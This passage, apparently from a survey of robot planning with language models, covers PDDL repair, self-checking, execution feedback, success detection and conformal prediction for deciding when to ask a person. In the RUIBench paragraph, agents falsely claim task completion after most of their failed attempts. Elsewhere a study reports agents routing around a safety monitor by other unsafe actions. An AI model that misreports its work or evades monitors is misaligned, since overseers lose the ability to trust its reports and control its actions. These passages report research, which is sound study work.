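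The established method is symbolic, meaning it works through the formal rules without a language model. It runs every test plan, lists the edits that could correct each failure and finds the smallest set that corrects them all. If the edited model fails other tests, the method searches again with those failures included, and it stops only when every test passes.

The researchers also gave the repair task to 15 language models, nearly all with publicly available weights. One prompt contained only the faulty domain, and the other added the test plans. F1 measures how well the proposed edits match those that would undo the injected errors.

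| Method | Used the test plans | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Yes | 0.49 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.38 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning effort | No | 0.69 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning effort | Yes | 0.82 | 92% |
| GLM 5.2, high reasoning effort | No | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, high reasoning effort | Yes | 0.82 | 85% |

Language models have improved quickly at this job. With default settings and no test plans, the best model released in 2025 had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.85 for the best released in 2026.

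The mug example shows why a language model finds the intended repair more often. Either of two edits would give the correct result for both of its test plans. One requires a place to be open before the robot puts something in it, and the other forbids it to be closed. The edits differ for a drawer whose state nobody has recorded, because PDDL treats any unlisted fact as false. Requiring "open" keeps the robot from using the drawer, while forbidding "closed" lets it try.

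The symbolic method treats "open" and "closed" as arbitrary labels, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two edits. A language model can use the meanings of these words. Its training text includes a great deal about cupboards and probably many PDDL files, so it is likely to suggest the condition a person would have written.

With weak tests, the symbolic method can choose from even more repairs. Suppose the only plan that must succeed is one that opens the cupboard. The method could then make the bad mug plan fail by requiring an empty hand for putting things away. Every test would pass, but the robot could never put anything away, because it has to hold an object to do so.

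The method passed every test but had an F1 of only 0.49. On average, it recovered 41% of the edits that would have undone the injected errors. It left the other errors in place or made different edits that satisfied the tests. Passing all the tests is therefore weaker evidence of a correct model than it sounds.

The language models had the opposite weakness, since nothing forces their edits to satisfy the tests, even when the prompt includes the test plans. In Thoughtful, a domain based on a solitaire card game, GLM 5.2 passed only 6% of the tests without the test plans, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 6% with them.

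DeepSeek averaged 92% across the 12 domains, but almost all of its failures were in one. If that domain scored 6%, the other 11 must have averaged over 99%. Its repairs were usually excellent, but a builder couldn't have told from the answer alone that the one for Thoughtful was bad.

Running the tests would have shown this, so a language model could propose several repairs, and a program could keep one that passes every test or use the symbolic method if none does. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest combining the two methods more closely, with the language model ranking or filtering the possible edits and the symbolic method ensuring that the chosen set passes. They have not yet built this system. It would guarantee only that the repaired model passes the tests supplied, but it should choose more sensible edits when more than one set passes.

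As with LLM-DMGR, the competition domains are public, so the language models may score lower on a new robot's actions. The researchers also ran each setting only once, and they excluded a domain whose deliberately misleading names would have removed the models' main advantage. A builder who labels actions "a1" and "a2" would also lose much of that advantage.

### The dispute over self-checking

Kambhampati's research group has long argued that programs should check what language models propose. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design for this. The language model suggests a plan, several critics examine it, and a controller combines their objections into the next prompt. Critics that judge correctness must be reliable programs, such as VAL, but language models may judge softer matters, such as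 whether a plan fits people's preferences.

In LLM-Modulo, experts help to write and check the action model once for each domain, and users fill in missing details once for each problem. Neither group corrects individual plans, because that would take too much time and because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be solving the problem instead of the LLM.

The position rests on the claims that language models cannot reliably plan and cannot reliably check plans. In early 2024, there was good evidence for the first claim. GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 Blocksworld problems, and about 4% when the actions and objects had misleading names. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, it solved 82% of the ordinary problems but only about 10% of the renamed ones. A checker that rejects bad plans can't help much if the language model never produces a good one.

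Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the second claim by giving 100 problems of each type to GPT-4. The types included Blocksworld, colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, and the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers to make 24. The last column shows the results when GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback, until a program identified a correct answer.

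| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks its own answers | Program reports the first error | Repeated attempts, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |

Self-checking raised the score in ordinary Blocksworld and lowered it on every other type of problem. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct answers it checked, so it often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Using the program to check answers helped on every type of problem. Outside ordinary Blocksworld, repeated attempts gave much of the benefit of detailed feedback, so the main advantage came from reliably recognising a correct answer.

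Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later got much better results from self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They put the preconditions and effects of every action in the prompt and instructed the model to go through its plan one action at a time, checking the preconditions and writing down the resulting state. If the model found a fault, it tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in its context.

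On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini did almost as well as with a perfect checker. These models predate the reasoning models of 2025, so some of the earlier failures probably came from the prompts.

The method did not improve the smaller Gemma 2 27B's performance on Blocksworld, and it raised Gemini's score on a harder set of delivery problems only from 18.9% to 32.8%. Some Blocksworld prompts included example critiques that the researchers had chosen because they agreed with a validator, so the method also had a little outside help.

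Reasoning models have since shown that language models can plan. They can propose, check and revise a plan within a single answer, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more new competition problems than the best conventional planner. The benefit of adding a planner now varies by model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a public planning benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% whether it planned alone or wrote PDDL for a planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with a planner it scored 100% on three sets and over 90% on the fourth.

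External checkers can also help train a model. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes using VAL's results as rewards. A model trained this way may plan well without a checker at run time, although it gained some of its skill from one.

Plans from language models still need an external check, even when the models are good at planning. If 97% of the plans are correct, a builder needs some way to find the other 3%, and a language model's assessment of its own plans offers no guarantee. A program like VAL can guarantee that a plan is correct, but only relative to the action model it uses, which is why Kambhampati and colleagues want experts to review the action model.

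Blocking bad steps doesn't ensure a good result. Dantas and colleagues describe a test of software agents in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and its findings may not apply to robots.

Most of the experiments on self-checking assume that the action model is already correct. Under the mug's faulty model, VAL would accept the two-step plan, and so might a language model that strictly followed the preconditions in its prompt. To detect that a mug can't pass through a closed door, the language model has to check the rules themselves instead of applying them. The models in the August 2026 repair study did this when they found missing conditions from the faulty domain alone. They may therefore be more useful for reviewing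 actions than for reviewing plans, which a validator can already do. But that study's errors were randomly generated, and a model may be less likely to detect a condition that it omitted itself.

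## Testing the knowledge against what happens in the world

The faulty planning model that lets a robot put a mug into a closed cupboard can pass a parser, a planner and a validator that uses the same rules, but the action fails the first time the robot tries it. The robot can learn from that failure if it compares what the model predicted with what happened.

### Predict, act and compare

The comparison is part of a loop:

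1. Use the action's effects to predict the next state.
2. Carry out the action.
3. Observe the new state.
4. List the facts that differ from the prediction.
5. Trace the differences to a cause, and change only what caused them.

Suppose the robot pushes the mug towards the closed cupboard and stops when it feels resistance.

| Fact | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Mug in cupboard | True | False |
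| Holding mug | False | True |
| Hand empty | True | False |
| Cupboard closed | True | True |

The three mismatches together suggest that the mug never left the hand. The fourth fact, which matches, is a clue to the reason.

The loop tests the robot's knowledge of its actions but not whether its goal is right, so it wouldn't detect the mistake if the robot put a dirty mug away with the clean ones.

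### Four causes of one mismatch

Now suppose the robot has finished the job but can't see the mug in the cupboard. At least four different things could have happened.

| Cause | What happened | Useful response | Harm from a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong task model | The door was shut, and the model didn't require it to be open | Add the condition | The robot blames its grip and pushes the mug against the door again |
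| Wrong perception | The mug is in the cupboard, behind a bowl | Look from another angle | The robot deletes a correct effect |
| Failed movement | The mug slipped out of the gripper | Pick it up again with a better grip | The robot adds a condition that the action doesn't need |
| Changed world | Somebody took the mug to make tea | Update the current state | The robot rewrites its rules because of a single event |

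Needless conditions are particularly hard to remove. If a mug slips once in a full dish rack, the robot might conclude that the rack must be empty before it can pick up a mug. It can then never plan to take a mug out of the rack, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A missing condition is more likely to be noticed, because the robot keeps acting and failing.

A failed task is weak evidence that the plan was wrong, because the robot may have failed to carry out a correct plan. *Verify2Act* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a plan would work if every skill succeeded and how often the skills do succeed. In its tests with a small robot arm and coloured blocks, the highest success rate for a single step was 82.5%. At that rate, if the steps are independent, a correct four-step plan would succeed only $0.825^4$, or 46%, of the time, so a robot that rejected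 plans after one failed attempt would reject this one more than half the time.

Researchers who diagnose failures by hand try to find the original error. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares the expected result of each subtask with the recorded state and labels the error that started the failure, not its consequences. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) uses the first error from which the robot never recovered and classifies it by the smallest change that would have prevented it. By that rule, a mug dropped from a loose grip is a movement failure even if the robot later runs out of time.

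Classifying a failure takes a lot of information. When three reviewers classified 30 failures for *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, their majority label matched the original in 27 cases, but they had video, the robot's history and the simulator's record of every object. A robot's own log contains only what its program measured. Extra sensors can help, and *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends recording touch and force to explain contact failures. A force sensor could distinguish a mug that slipped in mid-air from one that hit a door.

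Perception errors are the hardest for a robot to detect on its own, because it uses the same perception to check the result. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that could pick up a fish burger, classify it as a chicken burger and continue the task with the wrong burger.

### Feedback in words

An early way to give a language model the results of its choices was to add them to its prompt. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added short lines after each action stating whether it had succeeded or which objects were in view. The model then chose the next action.

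Tests of the method used a real robot arm that stacked blocks and sorted items on a table, with small random errors added to its movements.

| Feedback | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Objects listed once, at the start | 20% |
| Objects listed after every action | 45% |
| Success or failure of every action | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

Without a new list, the language model left out blocks that had been hidden at the start, and without the success signal, it didn't retry actions that had failed. Each task was run only ten times, but the gain from using both signals is large.

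In a real kitchen, the researchers added the same signals to SayCan, which otherwise assumes that each skill has worked. Success over 120 trials rose from 30.8% to 60.4%. The difference was greatest when people interfered with the robot. Under interference, SayCan alone completed none of the tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, while SayCan with the added signals completed 75%. A person supplied the object descriptions, so these results exclude most errors in recognising objects.

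Feedback that an action failed doesn't identify the cause. When a robot arm couldn't lift a purple block, the language model proposed finding a lighter one only after a hint that the block was too heavy. The model also sometimes chose objects that weren't there despite the feedback. Because the feedback existed only in the prompt, it didn't change any lasting rule.

A memory of past failures can keep a robot from repeating them. In *From Language to Action* (2026), many models took literally an instruction to put all the objects on a shelf and tried to move a large television, which the simulated robot couldn't grab. Remembering that failure could prevent another attempt, but models also sometimes wrongly concluded that they had recovered from a failure, and a memory would preserve that false conclusion too.

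### Connecting subtasks to movements

To notice that a step has failed, a robot has to know which step it is in. That is difficult when a person has taught it by guiding its arm through a whole task in one continuous movement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*, used a language model to help divide such movements into stages. Their system, GLiDE, works as follows:

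1. A person demonstrates the task a few times.
2. A language model lists the stages, such as reach, grasp and transport, and which can follow which.
3. The robot replays the demonstrations with random changes, such as a detour or an early opening of the gripper, and records whether each replay succeeds.
4. A classifier learns to assign every moment to a stage so that the order of the stages explains the successes and failures.

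The order is stored in a table $F$. The entry $F_{ij}$ is 0 if stage $j$ can directly follow stage $i$, and otherwise minus the number of stages skipped. Going from reach to transport skips the grasp, so its entry is −1. If $b_t$ lists the classifier's probabilities for the stages at time $t$, each move from one moment to the next gets the score

$$b_t^{\top} F\, b_{t+1}$$

Training pushes this score towards 0 throughout every successful replay and pushes the total for a failed replay to −1 or lower. The classifier can therefore learn where one stage ends and the next begins without anyone marking the boundaries.

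The next table compares GLiDE with plain imitation on three simulated tasks. Each cell gives the success rate without disturbances, then with them.

| Task | Plain imitation | GLiDE |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 93% / 20% | 85% / 40% |
| Lift a block | 99% / 18% | 99% / 39% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 38% / 3% | 25% / 15% |

GLiDE handled disturbances better but still failed most of the time, and it did somewhat worse on two tasks without disturbances. Some of its advantage may come from an extra control rule that pulls the arm towards the next stage after a large disturbance.

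When people knocked marbles off the spoon of a real robot that was scooping them from one bowl to another, the robot went back to scooping instead of carrying an empty spoon across. In MIT EECS's *Engineering household robots to have a little common sense*, Yanwei Wang explains that people don't have to program or demonstrate such recoveries. They did have to demonstrate failures for the marble task, because the researchers had no easy way to reset the bowls automatically. In a simpler task, tracing a path through coloured shapes, the arm could reset itself and collected 2,000 labelled attempts in two hours.

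GLiDE tests where the stages begin and end, but it assumes the language model's list of stages is right. When the researchers gave it a list of four stages for a task with five, it missed one.

### Correcting a formal model from one demonstration

*PDDL-ART*, from August 2026, also starts with a demonstration but produces a full set of PDDL rules. A vision-language model receives images and movement data from one demonstration, a short description of the task, the relevant objects and the names of the available actions. It must invent the predicates, preconditions and effects. The system then corrects the PDDL files in two stages.

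Before the robot moves, a parser and a planner check the files. The vision-language model compares the starting state in the file with the first image of the demonstration. It also compares the plan with the task description. Each check allows one round of corrections.

The simulated robot then carries out the plan. If an action fails, the vision-language model receives the failed action and the actions that succeeded before it, and makes a small correction. If every action runs, the system finds the part of the demonstration where the arm moved similarly. It then checks each precondition and effect in images from both the demonstration and the robot's attempt.

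Images don't show every fact the model needs, so it can also use a tool that measures distances and another that retrieves earlier facts. The oil-change task needs a record of earlier facts because the oil cap is on the engine at both the start and the end. Unless the rules record that the robot has opened the cap, the planner may treat the job as already done.

Kamale and Berenson, who developed the system, ran six engine-maintenance and cooking tasks ten times each. The table gives the share of runs in which the plan matched the demonstrated task.

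| Method | GPT-o3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL files without correction | 28.3% | 55.0% |
| Corrected before acting | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| Also corrected after acting | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Model writes the plan itself, with chain-of-thought | 70.0% | 78.3% |

Carrying out the plans exposed errors that the earlier checks had missed. With GPT-5.5, correcting these errors added ten successes in 60 runs, six of them on the oil change. Without these corrections, the PDDL files did no better than plans the model wrote itself.

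Kamale and Berenson warn that a mistaken visual check can introduce errors into a valid part of the model. If the gripper hides the mug, for example, the vision-language model might classify the hand as empty and delete the effect "holding mug" from the pick-up action. The planner could then no longer put anything away. Corrections sometimes caused such damage. On the larger cooking task, the share of GPT-5.5's files that produced any plan fell from 100% to 90% after the final stage, although the share with the right plan rose from 60% to 90%.

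The system also returns its last visual correction without testing it. Running the planner again would take little effort and would catch a correction that makes the task impossible.

### Judging success from images and video

PDDL-ART checks individual facts, but many robots need a simpler check, called success detection, of whether an attempt worked. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe it as the basis for deciding whether to try again or move on to the next step. Poor lighting, hidden objects and vague instructions make it harder, and a robot with several cameras has to combine their views.

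Google released a newer model for this work on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a vision-language model that watches live video, chooses the next step and leaves the detailed movements to another model. They report that it had the highest success-detection accuracy of the models they compared, and give results for two related abilities:

- In progress classification, the model assigns each video frame to one of five levels, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time, more than the competing models. Guessing evenly among the levels would give 20%.
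- In moment finding, the model identifies when an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were 0.96 seconds from the correct moment on average.

A one-second error hardly matters when a robot closes a cupboard, but it could make a cup overflow. The progress score is too low for a robot to rely on a single frame, though it could combine several. Google ran these tests itself, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

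Independent evidence on similar models is less encouraging. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models, not including ER 2, on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 77%.

The models did well when success depended on which object had moved but badly when it depended on contact, and none scored above 60% on assembly tasks. Judging whether a mug is on the right shelf should therefore be easier than judging whether the gripper has a firm hold on it.

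When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success". In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma 4 31B answered that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help, because Gemma's wrong answers contained longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the images to the area where the outcome was decided raised Gemini's score by about two points.

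Training a model to detect failures doesn't reliably help on other robots. All five specialised detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested scored below the general models they were built from. *Guardian* (2025), trained partly on failures constructed from successful recordings, beat its original model on the two test sets related to its training data but scored lower on average across the rest. Chen (2026) reports that *RoboJev* reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by a familiar type of robot, but it was slightly worse than its original model at ranking successes above failures on robots and laboratories absent from its training data.

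Agents sometimes miss a failure because they don't check the result. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots through coding agents. Claude ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming that the task was complete, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9% of its own. A fresh model that saw only the final images recognised most of these claims as false. The agents had usually made them without looking again.

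Checks on each grasp and placement agreed with human judgements 88.6% of the time, but reporting the errors left task success unchanged at 73.3%. A robot can complete every grasp and placement and still put the wrong mug in the cupboard, so it also needs to check whether it has achieved the goal.

### How false signals change what the robot learns

If a check wrongly reports that an action succeeded, the robot moves on and has no reason to correct its model. If the check wrongly reports a failure, the robot may repeat a finished action or change a correct rule.

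Suppose a robot tries 100 times to put a mug in the cupboard. It succeeds the 80 times the door is open and fails the 20 times it is closed. A detector recognises 90% of the successes and 65% of the failures. Its balanced accuracy is 77.5%, close to the best result in FailBench, and it has the same bias towards reporting success.

| Door | Real successes | Real failures | Signals of "done" | Signals of "failed" |
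|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80 | 0 | 72 | 8 |
| Closed | 0 | 20 | 7 | 13 |

The detector reports 79 successes, almost exactly the true number, but 15 of its signals are wrong. A correct overall success rate can therefore hide many errors that matter for learning.

If the robot keeps a condition only when it held in every success, the seven false signals of "done" make it discard the rule that the door must be open. The eight false signals of "failed" could make it look for another condition, such as the colour of the mug. Comparing success rates is safer, because the robot still measures a 90% success rate with the door open and 35% with it closed.

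Detector errors shrink the difference between two success rates. If the detector has a balanced accuracy of $B$ under both conditions, the observed difference is

$$(2B-1) \times \text{the true difference}$$

At 77.5%, this leaves 55% of the difference, and at 60% it leaves only 20%. The number of attempts needed to detect a small difference grows roughly with the inverse square of the fraction left, so it would be about 3 times as high at 77.5% and 25 times as high at 60%.

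More attempts help only if the errors are random. If the camera can't see through the closed door and the detector always reports that the mug is inside, the robot will get the same wrong signal every time. To check, it would have to open the door and look.

### Learning conditions by exploring

Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the same action works with the door open and fails repeatedly with it closed, the closed door is a better explanation than an occasional slip.

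*CausGround* (2026) learns preconditions and effects from attempts of this kind. It keeps a fact as a precondition if that fact consistently separates successes from failures, and keeps a change as an effect if that change consistently follows a successful action. It also separates rules that apply to many objects from exceptions. For example, opening a fridge and opening a microwave have the same result but may have different preconditions.

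Without further training, these rules raised vision-language models' average success rate from 24.9% to 53.3% in VirtualHome and from 43.0% to 57.0% in another household simulator. Perception was easier in the VirtualHome test than it would be in a home, because the researchers corrected images that didn't match the simulator's true state.

A robot can also choose which attempts to make. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), an agent starts with the predicates and the names of the actions and their objects, and selects actions that should reduce its uncertainty most. It has a limited number of attempts and receives imperfect observations. It can learn effects that depend on the situation or reach beyond the object it handles. For example, it could learn that moving a tray also moves every mug on it.

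Sometimes a robot's rules are right but the robot lacks a fact about one object. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) has the planner assume that a test will turn out well, so it can plan the rest of the task. For example, to clear away every movable object, the robot needs to know which ones move, so the planner schedules a test before the robot tries to carry an object off. If the object won't move, the robot changes the rest of the plan. The method treats each test as conclusive, so if the robot pushes a heavy object too weakly, it could wrongly conclude that the object can't be moved.

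True-or-false facts may also be too coarse to explain a failure. *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (2025) tested a robot with faulty knowledge about a cup on a table. Some failures depended on the distance to the table, some on the cup's angle, and some on a particular combination of properties. A robot that examined one property at a time could miss the combination.

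### Simulation and costly mistakes

Exploration does the least harm in a simulator, where the robot can break a mug and start again. *Verify2Act* uses a learned world model, which predicts the results of actions from recorded experience instead of hand-written physics. Before the robot moves, *Verify2Act* compares three possible plans, sampling three predicted outcomes for each. Such a model can reject a bad plan only if its training enables it to predict the plan's results.

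Good results in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. Bai and colleagues ran five tasks both in simulation and on a real arm. When Claude wrote programs that combined several actions, its success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 36% on the arm. When it chose one action at a time, the rate fell from 66.7% to 42%. The ranking of the two methods therefore reversed on the real arm, where grasps slipped and two cameras' estimates of an object's position could differ by 1.5 cm. A simulator can still expose a missing rule about a closed door, but it is less reliable for predicting how often a grasp will hold.

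Real trials also become impractical when failures are rare but serious. To show with 95% confidence that an action breaks a mug less than 1% of the time, a robot would need 299 attempts in a row without a breakage, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Those attempts would also have to resemble later use, because success with sturdy mugs is little evidence that the action is safe for thin glass.

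The most informative test may be too risky for the robot to try. Pushing a mug against a closed door would reveal the missing precondition that the door must be open, but it could also break the mug. The robot could instead push the door gently with an empty hand, or try the action in a simulator. If no safe test exists, it can ask a person before acting.

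## Deciding when to ask a person

A person can often answer in one word a question that a robot can't safely answer by trial and error. But every question interrupts someone, and a robot that asked about every object would save its owner little effort. Deciding when to ask is difficult because a language model can give a confident answer even when it lacks the information to support one.

### Three reasons to ask

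A robot may need to ask because the model lacks a fact, because the instruction has more than one meaning, or because only the user can know what they prefer.

| Reason | Example | What might settle it without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Is this mug clean? | A closer look, a better sensor |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Put the mug away" when there are two mugs | Earlier conversation, or a rule about what is safe |
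| Unknown preference | Does the owner keep mugs in the cupboard or on hooks? | The owner's past choices |

The robot may be able to find a missing fact itself. When neither observation nor memory settles an uncertainty that affects safety, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends looking from a more useful position, trying a limited test or asking for clarification. But the robot in Kirk and colleagues' kitchen had no sensor that could detect whether a mug was dirty, so looking again wouldn't have helped.

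A robot can resolve some ambiguous instructions from context. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The robot can use general knowledge to choose the plastic bowl, because metal may be unsafe in a microwave. If both bowls were plastic, it would have to ask.

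A robot should also base its question on why it needs to ask. If it asks where the mug goes and the owner answers "in the cupboard", it might conclude that all mugs belong there. Asking whether the mug is clean lets it learn what the choice depends on.

### Why confidence can mislead

Builders commonly estimate a model's uncertainty about an answer from three signals: the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among several samples, and the model's stated confidence.

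Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer tends to score lower than an equally sensible short one. Averaging over the tokens avoids this but lets easily predicted stock phrases raise the score, as probably happened in Kirk and colleagues' 2022 experiment.

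Synonyms cause another problem because they split the probability of a single answer. In the STARS experiment, GPT-3's probabilities for the mug were 48% for "dishwasher", 27% for "cupboard" and 21% for "cabinet". "Dishwasher" seemed well ahead, but "cupboard" and "cabinet" meant the same piece of furniture, and their combined probability was also 48%.

To measure agreement, the robot's program queries the model several times and counts how often each answer appears. Ren and colleagues did this with 20 prompts, each with a different random selection of worked examples. It worked well at some settings but took 20 times as long as a single query. In some cases, none of the 20 answers was right, so the right option had a confidence of zero. Samples from one model also lack the same information. If the prompt doesn't mention that the mug is dirty, all 20 answers may be the cupboard.

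The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Ren and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 write "Certain" or "Uncertain", and separately had it list every option that might be right. The lists gave the worst trade-off between success and human help of all the methods they compared. The one-word answers did fairly well at some success levels, but gave the builder no way to choose a level. A model generates the word "certain" the same way it generates any other text, so the word doesn't measure how often the model is right.

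Before relying on any of these signals, a builder needs to use test cases with known answers to measure how often answers with a given score are correct.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses such test cases to turn a model's confidences into a short list of options. The list contains the right option at a rate the builder chooses. Ren and colleagues used this method in a system called KnowNo. The language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and a program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter. Because each letter is a single token, the length of an option no longer affects its score, and the probabilities of the letters serve as confidences.

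The threshold comes from the following steps:

1. Collect $N$ calibration cases similar to those the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Score each case as one minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means the model gave the right option little confidence.
3. Choose an allowed error rate $\epsilon$. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. Call it $\hat q$.
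4. In a new case, keep every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

With 99 cases and an allowed error of 10%, the position is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.20.

| Where the mug could go | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.55 | Yes |
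| Dishwasher | 0.27 | Yes |
| Hook on the wall | 0.12 | No |
| Somewhere not listed | 0.06 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether the mug should go in the cupboard or the dishwasher.

The method works when the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score is therefore at least 90%. When that happens, the model has given the right option a confidence of at least 0.20, so the robot keeps that option.

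This argument doesn't require the confidences to be accurate, but inaccurate ones lead to more questions. If the model often assigned low confidence to right answers, the 90th score might be 0.95, so the threshold would fall to 0.05 and all four options would remain. If the 90th score were 0.60, only the cupboard would remain and the robot would act without asking.

For a task with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration sequence by the lowest confidence the model gave the right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. If the mug's four steps each had a separate 90% guarantee and their errors were independent, the robot would keep the right option at all four steps only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time.

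### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over similar cases and can hide poor results on one kind of object. If a tenth of the cases involve mugs, the robot could keep the right option in only half of those and in 94% of the others, and the overall rate would still be about 90%.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have collected. With 99 cases, the true rate for one set will usually lie between about 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the target rate would hold for 99% of calibration sets.

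The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the old ones. A builder who collects cases in office kitchens has no guarantee for a family home with different furniture and habits. It also fails if the owner of a familiar kitchen starts hanging the mugs on hooks. The robot may get no warning, because the model's confidence scores may look the same as before.

The right action may also be missing from the model's proposals, so KnowNo includes option E, "an option not listed here", which counts as the right answer in such cases. If option E passes the threshold along with another option, the robot asks, and the person can describe what to do. The model can still give nearly all its confidence to one wrong proposal, and the robot then acts on it. The allowed error rate includes those cases.

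Even with the right option on the list, the robot may fail to complete the task. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers questions accurately.

### How well KnowNo worked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. They used deliberately vague instructions, such as requests for "a few blocks" or for a block "next to" a bowl when the person had a particular side in mind. They set a target success rate of 85% and ran each method 200 times in each of three settings. KnowNo came closest to the target overall.

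Its main competitor used the same confidences without calibration. It added options to the list, starting with the most likely, until their combined confidence passed a chosen total. With a total of 90%, the mug's list would contain the cupboard, the dishwasher and the hook. The researchers then compared the methods on two physical robots, adjusting the competitor so that both methods chose the right plan equally often.

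| Robot and method | Right plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm sorting toy food** | | | |
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Uncalibrated total | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| **Mobile robot in an office kitchen** | | | |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Uncalibrated total | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

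Asking greatly improved success, and calibration removed some of the questions. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, so somebody had to be nearby almost every time. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so a robot doing ordinary chores should need to ask less often. In the kitchen, the success rate was 87% for plans but 76% for completed tasks. Most of that difference probably came from errors in movement or perception, which the guarantee does not cover.

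KnowNo copes with a language model's poor confidence estimates by asking a person more often. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B, whatever the options were. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo produced correct plans in the kitchen about as often as with PaLM 2, but it had to ask in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Labelling 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. A manufacturer could easily do that, but few households would want to. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect the cases while interacting with its user at home, which would also make them more similar to the cases it handles later.

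In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to improve the plans and confidence estimates used in this process. Their method guides a language model to account for its own uncertainty while planning, without further training. They report higher success and better safety than earlier language-model planners. Combined with conformal prediction, the method kept the statistical guarantee with fewer unnecessary questions.

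Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated household agent trained this way receives an incomplete instruction to rearrange one or more objects, and has to work out what the user wants with as few questions as possible. Such an agent doesn't need a separate threshold, but its builder loses the direct control over the error rate that KnowNo provides.

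### Inferring preferences from examples

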